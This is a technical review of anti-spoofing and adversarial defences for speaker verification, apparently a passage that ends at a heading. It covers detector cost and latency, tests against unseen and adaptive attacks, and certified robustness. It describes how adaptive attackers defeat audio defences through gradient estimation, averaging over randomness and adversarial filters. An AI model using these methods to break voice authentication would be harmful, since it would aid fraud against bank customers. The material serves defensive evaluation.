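Many recent countermeasures use AASIST as a classifier behind a large speech encoder. AASIST treats parts of the recording as points in a network, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring ones for further analysis. *SpAArSIST* (Firc, Staněk and colleagues, 2026) simplifies this classifier. The original keeps half of the points at each selection, while the preferred new version keeps 30% in training and 10% in use. The new version also scores each point by the size of its numbers instead of by a learned formula.

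| Classifier | MACs | Time | EER on ASVspoof 5 | EER on online recordings | Actual cost on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AASIST | 195.0 million | 7.17 ms | 4.49% | 4.64% | 0.272 |
| Preferred version | 154.7 million | 7.47 ms | 5.05% | 2.82% | 0.156 |
| Fastest version | 154.3 million | 4.32 ms | 5.27% | 2.26% | 1.900 |

The times are for one recording at a time on a graphics processor (GPU) and exclude the encoder. The preferred version does 20.7% less arithmetic than the original but takes slightly longer. The fastest version does almost the same amount of arithmetic as the preferred one in about 40% less time. (Its actual cost of 1.900 is what a detector that rejected every recording would get, so it would need calibration before anyone could use it.)

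A MAC count omits much of what takes time, such as moving data in and out of memory, sorting, and starting each small task on the GPU. The timings are also noisy. Three versions that differ only in how many points they kept during training should do identical work after training, and all three have 154.7 million MACs, but they took 6.97, 7.14 and 8.87 ms. The 0.3 ms difference between the original and the preferred version is therefore too small to be meaningful.

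The saving in arithmetic nearly vanishes in the complete system. Firc and colleagues say that the encoder dominates the total but don't give its MACs, so they have to be estimated. An encoder of this type produces about 50 sets of features per second and uses nearly all of its 300 million parameters for each set. Four seconds of speech then take roughly

300 million × 50 × 4 = 60 billion MACs

By a rough estimate, the new classifier saves 40 million MACs, or about 0.07% of the total. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* reports between 69.2 and 178.7 billion FLOPs for systems with encoders of various sizes. Even at the lowest figure, about 35 billion MACs, the saving would be only 0.12%. Removing the classifier altogether would save less than 1%. The main benefits of the new design are better accuracy on recordings found online and better calibration, although its EER on ASVspoof 5 is slightly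 higher.

Parameter counts reported under the same model name can also differ widely. AASIST has 0.30 million parameters in the comparison by Xiao and colleagues and 0.61 million as the classifier that Firc and colleagues started from. *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge* (Pascu, Oneata and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 317 million because that count includes the encoder.

### How to time a defence

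A useful timing test runs on the device where the system will be used, and its report lists the processor, number of cores, software and numerical precision. The tester should time the whole path from audio to decision, including feature extraction.

Longer recordings take longer to process, and for some encoders processing time grows faster than the recording's length. Short recordings don't always save time, however. Xiao and colleagues repeat short recordings to fill the four-second input in training, and a system that did the same in use would take as long to process a half-second "hello" as a full sentence. *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting* (2026) calls such padding impractical where delay matters, and proposes a detector for clips of 0.5 to 2 seconds. But deciding early can lead to more errors. The EER of RawTFNet-32 was above 10% on recordings shorter than two seconds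 and about 5% on those between two and four.

Batch size is the number of recordings the machine processes together. Suppose a GPU takes 20 ms for one recording and 80 ms for a batch of 16. Batching raises the throughput from 50 recordings a second to 200, but each customer waits 80 ms plus the time to fill the batch. A bank that answers live calls needs the delay for a batch of one, or a simulation of its real traffic, while throughput is enough for a company that scans an archive overnight.

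The first few runs are often slow because the program is still loading the model and preparing its code for the hardware. Testers usually discard these warm-up runs, but should report their times separately for a phone app that restarts each time someone wants to unlock the phone. On a GPU, the main program sends the work to the GPU and continues without waiting, so the tester has to wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock.

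An average can hide the slow cases. If 940 of 1,000 recordings take 40 ms and the other 60 take 400 ms, the mean is about 62 ms, a delay that no customer experiences. The median is 40 ms and the 95th percentile is 400 ms, so it is better to report the median along with the 95th or 99th percentile. (Biometric standards have their own rules for measuring processing time.)

### What a low real-time factor leaves out

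An RTF of 0.1 means that the system processes ten seconds of audio in one second. It doesn't include the time the system spends waiting for audio to arrive. *DarkStream* (2025) describes a system that disguises voices in live speech. Its encoder has an RTF of at most 0.004 on a GPU, but the complete system delays speech by 84 to 203 ms. The system collects audio in chunks of 60 ms, and in the slower setting it also waits for the next 140 ms of audio before processing each chunk, so a faster processor would barely shorten the delay. Although DarkStream isn't a defence against spoofing, a spoofing countermeasure that runs on a live call also has to wait for audio.

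When windows overlap, an RTF below 1 does not guarantee that a system can keep up with live audio. The phone-scam detector in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* analyses the latest ten seconds of a call and updates its score every two seconds, so it processes most of the audio five times. On an ordinary eight-core processor, its RTF ranged from 0.0437 to 0.4168 depending on the encoder, and the paper concludes that every version runs in real time. The paper defines RTF as processing time divided by the duration of the audio in each window. If that duration is the full ten seconds, the slowest version takes about 4.2 seconds per window and would fall steadily behind, because a new window arrives every two seconds. To keep up, it would need an RTF below 0.2.

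### Void, a fast replay detector from 2020

In *Void*, Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues (2020) aimed to make a replay detector fast and light enough for voice assistants. Engineers at a large technology company had told them that they would normally reject anything that added a delay of 100 ms or more, that one GPU might have to handle 100 or more voice sessions at once, and that the EER should be around 10% or lower.

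Void relies on the fact that loudspeakers distort sound in characteristic ways. In one of the researchers' examples, about 70% of the power in a live voice lay below 1 kHz, whereas a phone's loudspeaker spread the same share over frequencies up to about 4 kHz. Void summarises such patterns in 97 numbers and passes them to a support vector machine, a simple classifier. Ahmed and colleagues compared it on the ASVspoof 2017 replay recordings with the competition's official baseline and with one of the deep networks from the winning entry:

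| | Void | Official baseline | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per recording | 97 | 14,020 | 84,770 |
| Time per recording | 35 ms | 62 ms | 270 ms |
| Average memory | 2.0 MB | 173.7 MB | 304.2 MB |
| EER | 11.6% | 23.0% | 7.4% |

The Void paper reports that Void was about eight times faster than the deep network and used 153 times less memory. It was 1.8 times faster than the official baseline and used 87 times less memory. Void was also far more accurate than the baseline, though less accurate than the published deep network.

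The last column combines results from two versions of the network. Ahmed and colleagues took the 7.4% EER from the paper that introduced the network, but measured time and memory on their own reconstruction, which had an EER of 12.7%, slightly worse than Void's. The reconstruction used the same layout and settings as the original, so the original probably ran at a similar speed, and the trade-off between speed and accuracy was probably real.

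Ahmed and colleagues also ran the tests on a server with two Xeon processors, 260 GB of memory and a GPU. The results compare the three methods on that machine and don't measure how long Void would take on a phone or a smart speaker. The memory figure is an average, so the peak could be higher.

Void's EER was only 0.3% on 255,173 recordings that the researchers collected themselves, compared with 11.6% on the public recordings. Tests on researchers' own data may therefore overstate accuracy. Void alone met the engineers' limit on delay, but its error rate on the public recordings exceeded their limit.

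### Small detectors in 2026

Pascu and colleagues wanted a detector that journalists could run in a web browser without uploading confidential recordings. They took a speech encoder with 310 million parameters and 24 main layers, kept the first seven layers, and added a linear classifier, which left 101 million parameters. On a single processor core, the full encoder needs about nine seconds to process five seconds of audio. In the browser, the shortened version takes 3.4 seconds on a fast desktop processor (a Ryzen 7 7800X3D) and 4.2 seconds on a common laptop processor (an Intel i3-1215U). These times give real-time factors of 0.68 and 0.84. Both are below 1, but a caller who had spoken for five seconds would still wait another three or four seconds for a decision.

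The browser extension uses 1 GB of memory. At four bytes each, 101 million parameters take only about 0.4 GB, so the peak is around two and a half times the size of the parameters. (The paper also equates the Chrome Web Store's 2 GB limit with 181 million parameters. At four bytes each these would take 0.72 GB, so the limit is looser than the paper suggests.)

Shortening the encoder improved accuracy. The average EER over six collections not used in training was 8.4% with seven layers and 16.9% with all 24, perhaps because the early layers keep more of the fine distortion left by speech synthesis. The 8.4% is probably a little optimistic, since the researchers chose seven layers based on results from the same six collections. The EER was 10.4% with six layers and 11.6% with eight.

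Shahriar's detector, with 159,875 parameters, is over 600 times smaller. It converts a recording into three spectrograms, each with a different balance between time and frequency detail, and runs the same network on all three. One pass takes 937 million FLOPs. The EER was 0.16% on synthetic speech from ASVspoof 2019 and 5.09% on replayed speech. Both results come from the development set, which Shahriar also used to choose the best version of the model, so they don't measure accuracy on fresh data. On recordings of public figures found online, the EER was 4.81%. Pascu and colleagues got 6.6% on the same collection without training on any of it, whereas Shahriar trained on other speakers from it. The small model may therefore do worse on a source it wasn't trained on.

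*SENTRY* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for telephone networks, designed for a reconfigurable chip. The detector avoids multiplication as far as possible because additions, comparisons and shifts need simpler circuits. The researchers report a decision in 220 nanoseconds, over a million times faster than the browser detector. That time excludes extracting the features, which an ordinary processor core has to do first. They didn't time that step or the complete system, and they say that most of the delay before a verdict would come from collecting enough audio.

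The design software estimated that the whole chip, including the processor, would draw 2.94 watts. Multiplying this by 220 nanoseconds would give 0.65 millionths of a joule per decision, but that excludes the energy used for nearly all of the work. If the chip monitored one call for five seconds, it would use about 15 joules. Serving many calls at once would reduce the energy per call, but how many it can serve depends on how long feature extraction takes, which was not measured.

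SENTRY's EER was 1.25% on one collection of synthetic speech and 5.05% on another that Banerjee and colleagues had passed through a simulated telephone line. Every synthesis method in the tests also appeared in the training data, so these results don't show how SENTRY would perform on a new one.

### Has anyone met the targets for phones?

Kamel and colleagues set targets for detecting synthetic speech on a phone as the audio arrives. The model should be under about 5 MB, decide in less than 200 ms and have a real-time factor (RTF) below 0.1 on a standard mobile processor. They reported that no published design met both the size and delay limits. Their literature search ended in March 2026, so a newer design could meet both.

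One candidate is ARCAS 90M, a commercial detector. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper by its vendor, reports 89 ms per file and a real-time factor of 0.030, but calls its timings vendor-reported and indicative. If the name refers to 90 million parameters, the parameters would take about 360 MB of memory at four bytes each.

| Detector | Size | Processing time | Where measured |
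|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Under about 5 MB | Under 200 ms, RTF under 0.1 | Mobile processor |
| RawTFNet-16 | About 0.3 MB, from its parameters | None given | – |
| Shahriar | 0.62 MB | None given | – |
| Pascu and colleagues | About 400 MB, from its parameters | 3.4 s, RTF 0.68 | One desktop core |
| ARCAS 90M | About 360 MB, from its name | 89 ms, RTF 0.030 | Vendor's own figure |
| Void | 2.0 MB of memory in use | 35 ms | Server |

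None of these refutes the claim, because the two smallest models lack timings and the two largest are far over the size limit. Shahriar's model does so little arithmetic that it could plausibly meet the delay target, and timing it on a phone would show whether it does.

Judging by its reported figures, Void (2020) comes closest to meeting the requirements. Its memory and delay are under the limits, and its RTF would be below 0.1 for any recording longer than 0.35 seconds. But it was timed on a server, and it analyses a complete command instead of speech as it arrives. Its designers built it to detect replayed speech, though it also detected 90.2% of the synthesised voices they tried. Kamel and colleagues' claim therefore depends heavily on their requirements for mobile hardware and streaming.

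### Added cost and total cost

Installing a defence adds to the computation, memory and delay of the bank's system. The bank weighs these increases against the attacks that the defence stops, but it needs the totals for the complete system to tell whether the system will run on a given phone.

Suppose the bank's verifier needs 40 ms and 100 MB of memory, and a countermeasure needs 30 ms and 60 MB. If they run one after the other, the countermeasure adds 30 ms of delay. If they run at the same time on separate processors, it adds no delay, because the verifier finishes last. The countermeasure still uses just as much energy, and the memory for both must be available at once.

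If a system already does part of a defence's computation, adding the defence can take much less computation than running it alone. Ahmed and colleagues combined Void with a second detector that uses MFCCs, a common summary of the speech spectrum. This lowered the EER from 11.6% to 8.7% and raised the total time to around 60 ms. They argue that a voice assistant already computes MFCCs to recognise words, so the features need no extra computation. That is true, but the second detector still has to run. A door lock that doesn't recognise words would have to compute the MFCCs as well as run the detector.

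The same reasoning applies to large encoders. Pascu and colleagues left their encoder unchanged and trained only the classifier, which they report has 769 parameters. A bank whose verifier already used the same encoder could add that classifier with almost no extra computation or memory. Firc and colleagues adjusted the encoder while training their detector, so the bank would have to store and run a second encoder.

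### Defences that run the recogniser many times

Voting defences, including randomised smoothing, run the verifier once for every altered copy of a recording. They add no parameters and almost no stored size, so a table listing only those two measures would not show the extra computation.

If one run of the verifier takes 15 ms and 2 billion MACs, 20 copies take 300 ms and 40 billion MACs when processed in turn. A GPU may process all 20 as one batch in much less than 300 ms, but the arithmetic stays the same, and the activations need up to 20 times as much memory. (The system doesn't have to recompute the customer's stored reference embedding, which stays the same for every copy.)

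A system that takes a majority vote over 21 copies can stop as soon as 11 agree, since the other ten can't change the result. This saves nearly half the work on clear cases and none on the closest ones. The system can also reduce the work by using fewer copies, or just one, as Joshi and colleagues did.

Other defences also run models repeatedly, but less obviously. Detectors that compare scores before and after purification run the verifier twice, and Wu and colleagues' detector would run it ten times with a chain of nine reconstruction models. Diffusion purifiers run their own network once for each noise-removal step. For all these defences, the tester should report how many times each model runs and multiply its MACs by that number.

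### A quick screen before a slow detector

The bank can avoid running an expensive detector on every call. Suppose a quick screen takes 10 ms and sends the most suspicious 5% of recordings to a detector that takes 200 ms:

average delay = 10 + (0.05 × 200) = 20 ms

The worst case is 10 + 200 = 210 ms, slightly longer than running the detector alone, but only one recording in 20 takes that long. The median is 10 ms. Memory use doesn't fall in the same way, because both models have to stay loaded unless the system can tolerate the delay of loading the detector when needed.

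*A Lightweight Dual-Factor Acoustic Authentication System via Cascaded GMM-DTW Architecture* (2026) describes a system that checks a spoken password in two stages, first with a coarse statistical filter and then with a more detailed comparison of the recordings. It reports a maximum delay of 9.82 ms on one processor core. This shows that older, simpler methods can be fast on cheap hardware even in the slowest case, but the system is not a general detector of synthetic speech.

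Screening also affects security. Any attack that the screen clears never reaches the detector, however good the detector is. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and the detector catches 95% of those it receives. These figures are invented, and the referral shares are for ordinary traffic:

| Set-up | Average delay | Attacks cleared by the screen | Attacks that get through in total |
|---|---|---|---|
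| Detector on every recording | 200 ms | – | 50 |
| Screen refers 5% | 20 ms | 200 | 240 |
| Screen refers 20% | 50 ms | 40 | 88 |

With a referral rate of 5%, the bank cuts processing time by 90% but lets through nearly five times as many attacks as with the detector alone. A higher referral rate stops most of those additional attacks and is still four times faster than the detector alone. The tester therefore has to measure missed attacks on the complete system at each screen setting.

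The average delay also holds only if the traffic stays the same. Banerjee and colleagues point out that attackers can flood a call centre with synthetic voices. If the share of referred recordings rose from 5% to 50%, the average would go from 20 ms to 110 ms, and a processor that could handle 50 recordings a second would manage only nine. Genuine customers would queue behind the attacks, so the bank should size its servers for such a flood.

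## Attacks the defence was not built for, and attackers who know it

A bank that installs a countermeasure this year will face speech synthesisers released next year. It may also face an attacker who has obtained the same countermeasure and practised on it. An evaluation therefore needs three separate tests:

| Test | Did the developers use this attack to build the defence? | Does the attacker know about the defence? |
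|---|---|---|
| Known attack | Yes | No |
| Unseen attack | No | No |
| Adaptive attack | Possibly | Yes |

A low error rate on known attacks doesn't establish that a defence will stop unfamiliar attacks or attackers who know about it. A detector learns whatever separates genuine speech from fakes in its training data, which may be a flaw common to all synthetic speech or a faint buzz that only one program produces. Either gives a low error rate on that program's output, so evaluators have to test the detector on other synthesisers to find out which it learned. Success on unseen attacks doesn't establish that a defence resists adaptive attackers either, because the recordings in a fixed test set can't change in response to the defence. Lan and colleagues say that a feasible defence must at least resist attackers who don't know about it.

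### Unseen attacks that resemble the training data

The ASVspoof 2019 collection has six attacks for training and 13 different ones for the final test. In *Not All Attacks Are Learned Equally in Speech Deepfake Detection*, Singh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that uses a large speech encoder on the six training attacks. It had an EER of 0.56% on the 13 test attacks, which suggests that it detects new attacks well.

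They then retrained the detector six times, each time leaving out two of the four text-to-speech attacks. In the five runs that kept at least one of attacks A1 and A4 in the training data, the EER stayed between 0.52% and 1.52%. When both were left out, it rose to 17.81%. Many of the "unseen" test attacks therefore probably share telltale flaws with A1 and A4.

Other collections were much harder for the same detector. The last column shows a revised training method, which starts with the less influential attacks and adds A1 and A4 later:

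| Test collection | EER, standard training | EER, revised training |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.56% | 0.60% |
| ASVspoof 2021 | 3.04% | 1.48% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 25.43% | 21.04% |
| Fake-or-Real | 42.07% | 25.97% |

The detector fails on Fake-or-Real because the fakes differ from the ones it learned from, not because they are too advanced, as the collection dates from 2019. The revised training helps, but a version that held back only A4 made results on ASVspoof 5 slightly worse (27.00%) while improving them on the other three collections, so a gain on one unseen collection is weak evidence of a gain on another.

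Detectors also do worse on recordings made outside the laboratory. In 2022 Müller and colleagues tested twelve detectors, trained on ASVspoof 2019, on speech from the internet and found that performance worsened by up to 1,000%. Newer detectors do better, but one that Alavi trained in the standard way in 2026 still made far more errors on online recordings than on speech from the collection it was trained on.

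Fake recordings found online are unfamiliar to a detector because the synthesiser may be new and the audio has usually been through compression, noise or echo. Ali, Subramani and Malik (2024), in *Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection*, point out that an online fake may be just a clean fake with such processing applied, which they call laundering. They therefore trained a detector on laundered audio.

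### One detector against sixteen attacks

Ali and colleagues took a tenth of the ASVspoof 5 training recordings and made nine altered copies of each, adding echo or one of five background noises, compressing, resampling or filtering. They trained AASIST on the original and altered recordings together and tested it on the competition's 16 evaluation attacks. Some of the results were:

| Attack | Minimum cost | EER |
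|---|---|---|
| A29, a modern synthesiser | 0.173 | 6.7% |
| A17, another synthesiser | 0.428 | 14.9% |
| A18, which is A17 with an adversarial filter | 0.865 | 30.2% |
| A30, which is A18 with a second adversarial filter | 1.0 | 41.2% |
| A19, an older synthesiser | 1.0 | 56.7% |
| All 16 attacks pooled | 0.662 | 25.3% |

The two filters alter fake speech to make it harder to detect. When both are applied, the detector is no more useful than accepting everyone or rejecting everyone. The attacks fall between unseen and adaptive, because their makers tuned them against stand-in detectors.

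A19 uses no adversarial filter. An EER above 50% means the detector tended to score these fakes as more genuine than real speech. The extra training also didn't always help where one would expect it to. The detector had trained on plenty of background noise, but its minimum cost was 0.857 on A26, which adds background noise to an earlier synthesiser's output.

The minimum cost also depends on the transmission channel. On A17, it was 0.101 for recordings without a codec and 0.548 for one of the narrowband codecs. The second figure is more relevant to a bank that takes calls over an ordinary phone line.

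These results no longer show what current detectors can do, but performance still varies widely between attacks. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports a pooled EER of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5, with a range from 0.48% on A29 to 7.74% on A28. A28 was only moderately difficult for AASIST, so one detector's weak points can't be inferred from another's. EER varied less between codecs, from 2.88% to 4.48%. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) describes a combined system that still has trouble with A19 and six adversarial attacks, including A18 and A30. Wang and colleagues also report in their 2026 account of the competition results that performance degrades under adversarial attacks.

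One vendor claims to have closed the gap. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), the developer's own paper, reports a pooled EER of 0.14% and a detection rate of at least 99.9% on 15 of the 16 attacks, including both kinds of adversarial filter. This needs independent confirmation. The attacks have been public since 2024, and a developer free to use any training data may have included speech from the same synthesisers, in which case the attacks are no longer unseen.

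### Why a pooled figure needs the per-attack results

Suppose a test has 16 attacks with equal numbers of recordings. A detector misses 1% of the recordings from 15 of them and every recording from the last. Its pooled miss rate is

(15 × 1% + 100%) ÷ 16 ≈ 7.2%

This looks tolerable, but an attacker can choose which synthesiser to use, and anyone who picks the last one will get past the detector every time. The pooled figure would also improve if the tester added more easy attacks. The tester should therefore publish the miss rate for each attack at the same operating threshold, and for each combination of attack and channel if there are enough recordings. (Separate EERs show which attacks are hard, but each uses a different threshold.)

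New kinds of attack can differ from those a defence was built for. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) tests a detector called X-AASIST on fakes from synthesisers built around neural codecs. Its EER was 9.07% on ASVspoof 5 and 33.09% on these fakes. Training on such fakes lowered the error, but the detectors learned to recognise the traces of particular codecs. If phone networks adopt the same codecs for ordinary calls, detectors that are good at catching these fakes will be more likely to flag genuine customers.

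### Twenty-two transformations against attackers who know them

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) report the most extensive adaptive test for adversarial audio in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*. They built an evaluation platform called SpeakerGuard and tested 22 transformations, which are simple purifiers. Seven are filters and other direct changes to the waveform, seven compress speech, and eight are versions of a new method called feature compression. Feature compression groups similar moments of a recording and replaces each group with its average. The grouping starts from randomly chosen points, so the result varies a little each time.

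They used seven base attacks, four white-box and three black-box, at various strengths. The task was closed-set identification of ten people from 1,000 recordings. In the first round, the attacker didn't know about the transformation. These are some of the identification accuracies:

| Transformation | No attack | Ten-step white-box attack | Quietest white-box attack | Signal-processing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
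| None | 99.8% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Added noise | 89.2% | 77.8% | 89.1% | 40.6% |
| Rounding the samples | 86.8% | 61.2% | 86.8% | 31.7% |
| Averaging neighbouring samples | 98.1% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 21.9% |
| MP3, constant bit rate | 96.4% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 11.4% |
| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6% | 0.0% | 87.4% | 8.9% |
| Feature compression (best version) | 94.0% | 16.3% | 91.4% | 26.7% |

Averaging and variable-rate MP3 harm genuine speech least, but they are useless against the ten-step attack. Testing with only the quietest attack would not show this, because all six transformations look successful against it. Added noise has the best average over all the attack settings, about 80%, but that average includes the 40.6%.

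Stronger attack settings didn't always do more damage. With added noise, accuracy was 77.8% under ten steps of the white-box attack and 81.2% under 100. Testing only the 100-step attack would have overstated the defence, so it's safer to try several settings and report the lowest accuracy.

In the second round, the attacker knew the transformation and adapted the attack to it. Most of the transformations became ineffective, including all five that earlier researchers had proposed for speaker recognition. Randomised ones such as added noise and feature compression failed against white-box attackers but still resisted most black-box attacks.

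### Hidden gradients and randomness

A white-box attack finds the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the audio moves the score most, and changes the audio slightly in that direction. Some defences stop the attack only by hiding the gradient.

Rounding is the simplest case. If the system rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of some value, a tiny change usually disappears and the score doesn't move. The attacker's software then computes a gradient of zero, which doesn't show which way to change the audio. Larger changes still move the score, so an attacker who knows about the rounding can estimate the overall slope and use that instead. Chen and colleagues confirmed that rounding then gave much less protection.

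Randomness hides the gradient differently, by changing it slightly on each run of the system. An attack that uses only one run at a time therefore keeps changing direction, but averaging over many runs gives a steady one. Chen and colleagues criticise an earlier study of added noise, apparently the one by Joshi and colleagues, for not handling the randomness properly. If so, the 97.7% accuracy that smoothing achieved there under the larger attack was partly due to a weak attack.

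A defence can also survive an adaptive attack because the attack is poorly suited to it. Constant-rate compression withstood the white-box attacks, which got around the hidden gradient by treating compressed speech as nearly the same as the original. Chen and colleagues checked this approximation and found it reasonable for rounding and variable-rate compression but poor for constant-rate compression. They concluded that a better approximation might work and left it for later research, so the result doesn't establish that constant-rate compression is robust.

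An attacker who knows the defence can always ignore that knowledge, so the best adaptive attack can't do worse than the best ordinary one. Yet one black-box attack became less successful when it was adapted to variable-rate compression. Chen and colleagues say the likely reason is that the varying bit rate spoiled the attack's estimates. A tester who sees such a drop should improve the attack before giving the defence any credit.

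### Feature compression, adversarial training and the cost of an attack

Chen and colleagues went on to combine the transformations with adversarial training, using a neural network that identifies 251 people. All the attacks in this table are adaptive:

| Recogniser | No attack | 100-step white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.06% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 95.67% | 53.83% |
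| Adversarial training and median filter | 92.76% | 44.13% |
| Adversarial training and added noise | 95.57% | 59.22% |
| Adversarial training and feature compression | 97.81% | 85.50% |

Two defences together can be worse than one, as happened with the median filter. Feature compression helped in both columns, and at this point it was almost 32 points better than adversarial training alone.

The researchers then tuned the attack on 1,000 of the recordings. They averaged over more runs and varied the size and number of the steps until further effort made no difference. Accuracy fell to 60.62% with feature compression and 47.0% without it. The gap was now 13.62 points, so well over half of the defence's apparent advantage existed only because the earlier attack was too weak.

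The defence also increased the computation needed for the attack. The best attack on adversarial training alone ran the recogniser 100 times for each recording. With feature compression added, it needed 100 steps and averaged 275 runs at each step, for a total of 27,500 runs. That is 275 times as many, which Chen and colleagues describe as two orders of magnitude.

How much such an increase protects a bank depends on whether the attacker has a copy of the system. If one run takes 10 ms, the attack takes about four and a half minutes instead of one second, which wouldn't deter somebody trying to empty an account. These are white-box attacks, so the attacker makes the runs on their own copy and the bank sees none of them. An attacker without a copy has to query the live service. Chen and colleagues set their black-box attack at 200 rounds of 50 samples, so it could need around 10,000 queries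 for one recording, and a bank that locks an account after five failed attempts would stop it long before that. The lock gives no protection if the attacker can prepare the audio on a similar system and use it once.

### The cascaded purifier and a better-informed attacker

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial defense for automatic speaker verification by cascaded self-supervised learning models*, made an early adaptive test of a purifier. It was a forerunner of the nine-model chain described earlier. Its EERs of 22.94% against an unaware attacker and 40.69% against an aware one aren't a before and after, because they come from chains of different lengths:

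| Models in the chain | EER, attacker unaware | EER, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.02% | 54.55% |
| 1 | – | 53.68% |
| 2 | – | 47.62% |
| 3 | – | 40.69% |
| 10 | 22.94% | – |

The ten-model chain removed about two thirds of the EER caused by the unaware attacker, while the three-model chain removed a quarter of the EER caused by the aware attacker. The difference is due partly to the attacker's knowledge and partly to the shorter chain, and the published figures don't separate the two effects. The EER was still falling at three models, so ten would probably have brought it below 40.69%.

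However, the aware attacker had limited knowledge of the defence. Wu and colleagues assumed that this attacker knew how the reconstruction models were trained, trained a single substitute, and prepared the audio against the verifier with that substitute in front of it. Lan and colleagues define an adaptive attacker as one with full knowledge of the defence. Such an attacker would have prepared the audio against the verifier with the real reconstruction models in front of it. Wu and colleagues say this takes a great deal of memory and computation, but they report no results for an attacker willing to use those resources.

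The longer chain has its own price, too. With ten models in place, the EER on genuine speech rose from 8.87% to 17.32%.

### What an evaluator must disclose

A statement such as "accuracy under attack was 85%" means little without the conditions, because nearly any defence looks good against a sufficiently limited attacker. At a minimum, the evaluator should disclose:

- **The attacker's knowledge.** This covers the verifier, the defence, their settings and any random choices, and whether the attacker had the real models or substitutes.
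- **The query limit.** A black-box result should state how many times the attacker could try the system and whether it returned a score or only a decision.
- **The perturbation limit.** The report should give the largest change allowed to any sample, and also the signal-to-noise ratio, which is easier to relate to what people hear.
- **The attack's computation.** This means the number of steps, the runs averaged at each step, any restarts and the total time per recording.

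Whether a defence works can depend on how large a perturbation the attacker is allowed. When Chen and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.002, attackers using one black-box method gained nothing from knowing about four of the filters. At 0.02, the same knowledge lowered accuracy by at least 16 percentage points. Their best combined defence also failed against an attack with no fixed limit, which succeeded nearly every time once the speech had only about 36 times the power of the perturbation. Most listeners would notice that much noise, but that doesn't protect an automated phone line, where nobody is listening.

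It also helps to state how the audio reached the system. Chen and colleagues supplied files directly, which suits a test of the strongest attacker but doesn't measure attacks through a loudspeaker. Ideally, the evaluator would plot accuracy against the attacker's effort until the curve flattens, because a result measured before then depends on where the evaluator happened to stop.

### Certified robustness

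Attack tests can only show that a defence withstood the attacks that were tried. Certified robustness is instead a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the system's answer to a given recording. The proof usually comes from randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies described earlier.

Suppose the system adds noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a recording, and the tester establishes with high confidence that at least a share p of all such copies would get the same answer. If p is more than one half, the answer can't change for any perturbation smaller than the radius

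R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes it makes to the samples. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Its value is 0 at p = 50%, 1 at about 84% and 2 at about 97.7%. More noise or a clearer majority therefore gives a larger radius.

The guarantee holds however much the attacker knows or computes, so it covers adaptive attacks. But it covers only small perturbations of the recording that the tester certified. It doesn't apply to spoofing, because a replay or a cloned voice isn't a small perturbation of anything the customer said. It also ensures only that the system's answer stays the same, even if that answer names the wrong speaker.

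The guarantee also depends on where in the processing the system adds the noise, which is the main finding of *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*. The experiments used spoken keywords and environmental sounds, not speaker recognition, but speaker recognition systems process audio in much the same way. There are three common choices:

| Where the noise goes | What the certificate covers |
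|---|---|
| Into the waveform | Changes to the sound itself |
| Into the features | Changes to the features, with no directly comparable limit on the sound |
| Into the waveform, which the system then clips or rescales | Changes to the sound, but for the recogniser and the extra processing combined |

On environmental sounds at σ = 0.02, the system gave a correct, certified answer for 68.42% of recordings with noise added to the features, and for 65.53% with noise added to the waveform. These figures don't show which defence is stronger, because the first certificate covers changes to the features and the second covers changes to the waveform. Clipping can make a larger difference than where the noise is added. In the keyword test at σ = 0.0025, clipping lowered certified accuracy from 92.25% to 80.05% and changed the waveform over 200 times as much as the noise did.

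The radius is also hard to interpret on its own. At σ = 0.0025, the median radius was 0.007996 for both keywords and environmental sounds, but a perturbation of that size was 84 decibels quieter than the keywords and 91 decibels quieter than the environmental sounds, whose recordings were longer. The paper recommends reporting this relative level, how the system sets the volume, and any processing after the noise is added.

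Those levels are far below real attacks. The median radius was about 3.2 times σ at every noise level tested. This is the most the test could certify at 99.9% confidence with 10,000 noisy copies of each recording, even if every copy got the same answer. For four seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second, that radius corresponds to a perturbation 38 decibels quieter than the added noise. Many of the white-box attacks in the SpeakerGuard study were about 31 decibels quieter than the speech. To certify a recording against them, the system would have to add noise about 7 decibels louder than the customer's voice and still recognise her in practically every copy.

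Certification is also slow. At 15 ms a run, processing 10,000 copies one at a time takes two and a half minutes. An evaluator can run it on a test set, but a bank couldn't run it for each caller.

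## How many trials a test needs, and what biometric standards require

An error rate is an estimate from a limited number of trials. If a bank tested the same defence on a second set of recordings, it would get slightly different rates. A tester can calculate how large these differences are likely to be, and how many trials are needed to support a claim such as a FAR of 1 in 10,000.

### The margin of error

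Suppose that a verifier accepts 131 of 500 adversarial non-target trials, a FAR of 26.2%. If the trials are independent, the standard error of a rate p measured on n trials is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.262 × 0.738 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0197

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.9 percentage points, so the interval is 22.3% to 30.1%. If the tester repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials.

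The formula works badly for rare errors. With two errors in 1,000 trials, it gives 0.2% plus or minus 0.28 points, a range that extends below zero, which is impossible for an error rate. The exact binomial interval is 0.02% to 0.72%. Its top is about 30 times its bottom, so two errors are too few to estimate the system's security precisely.

### When a test finds no errors

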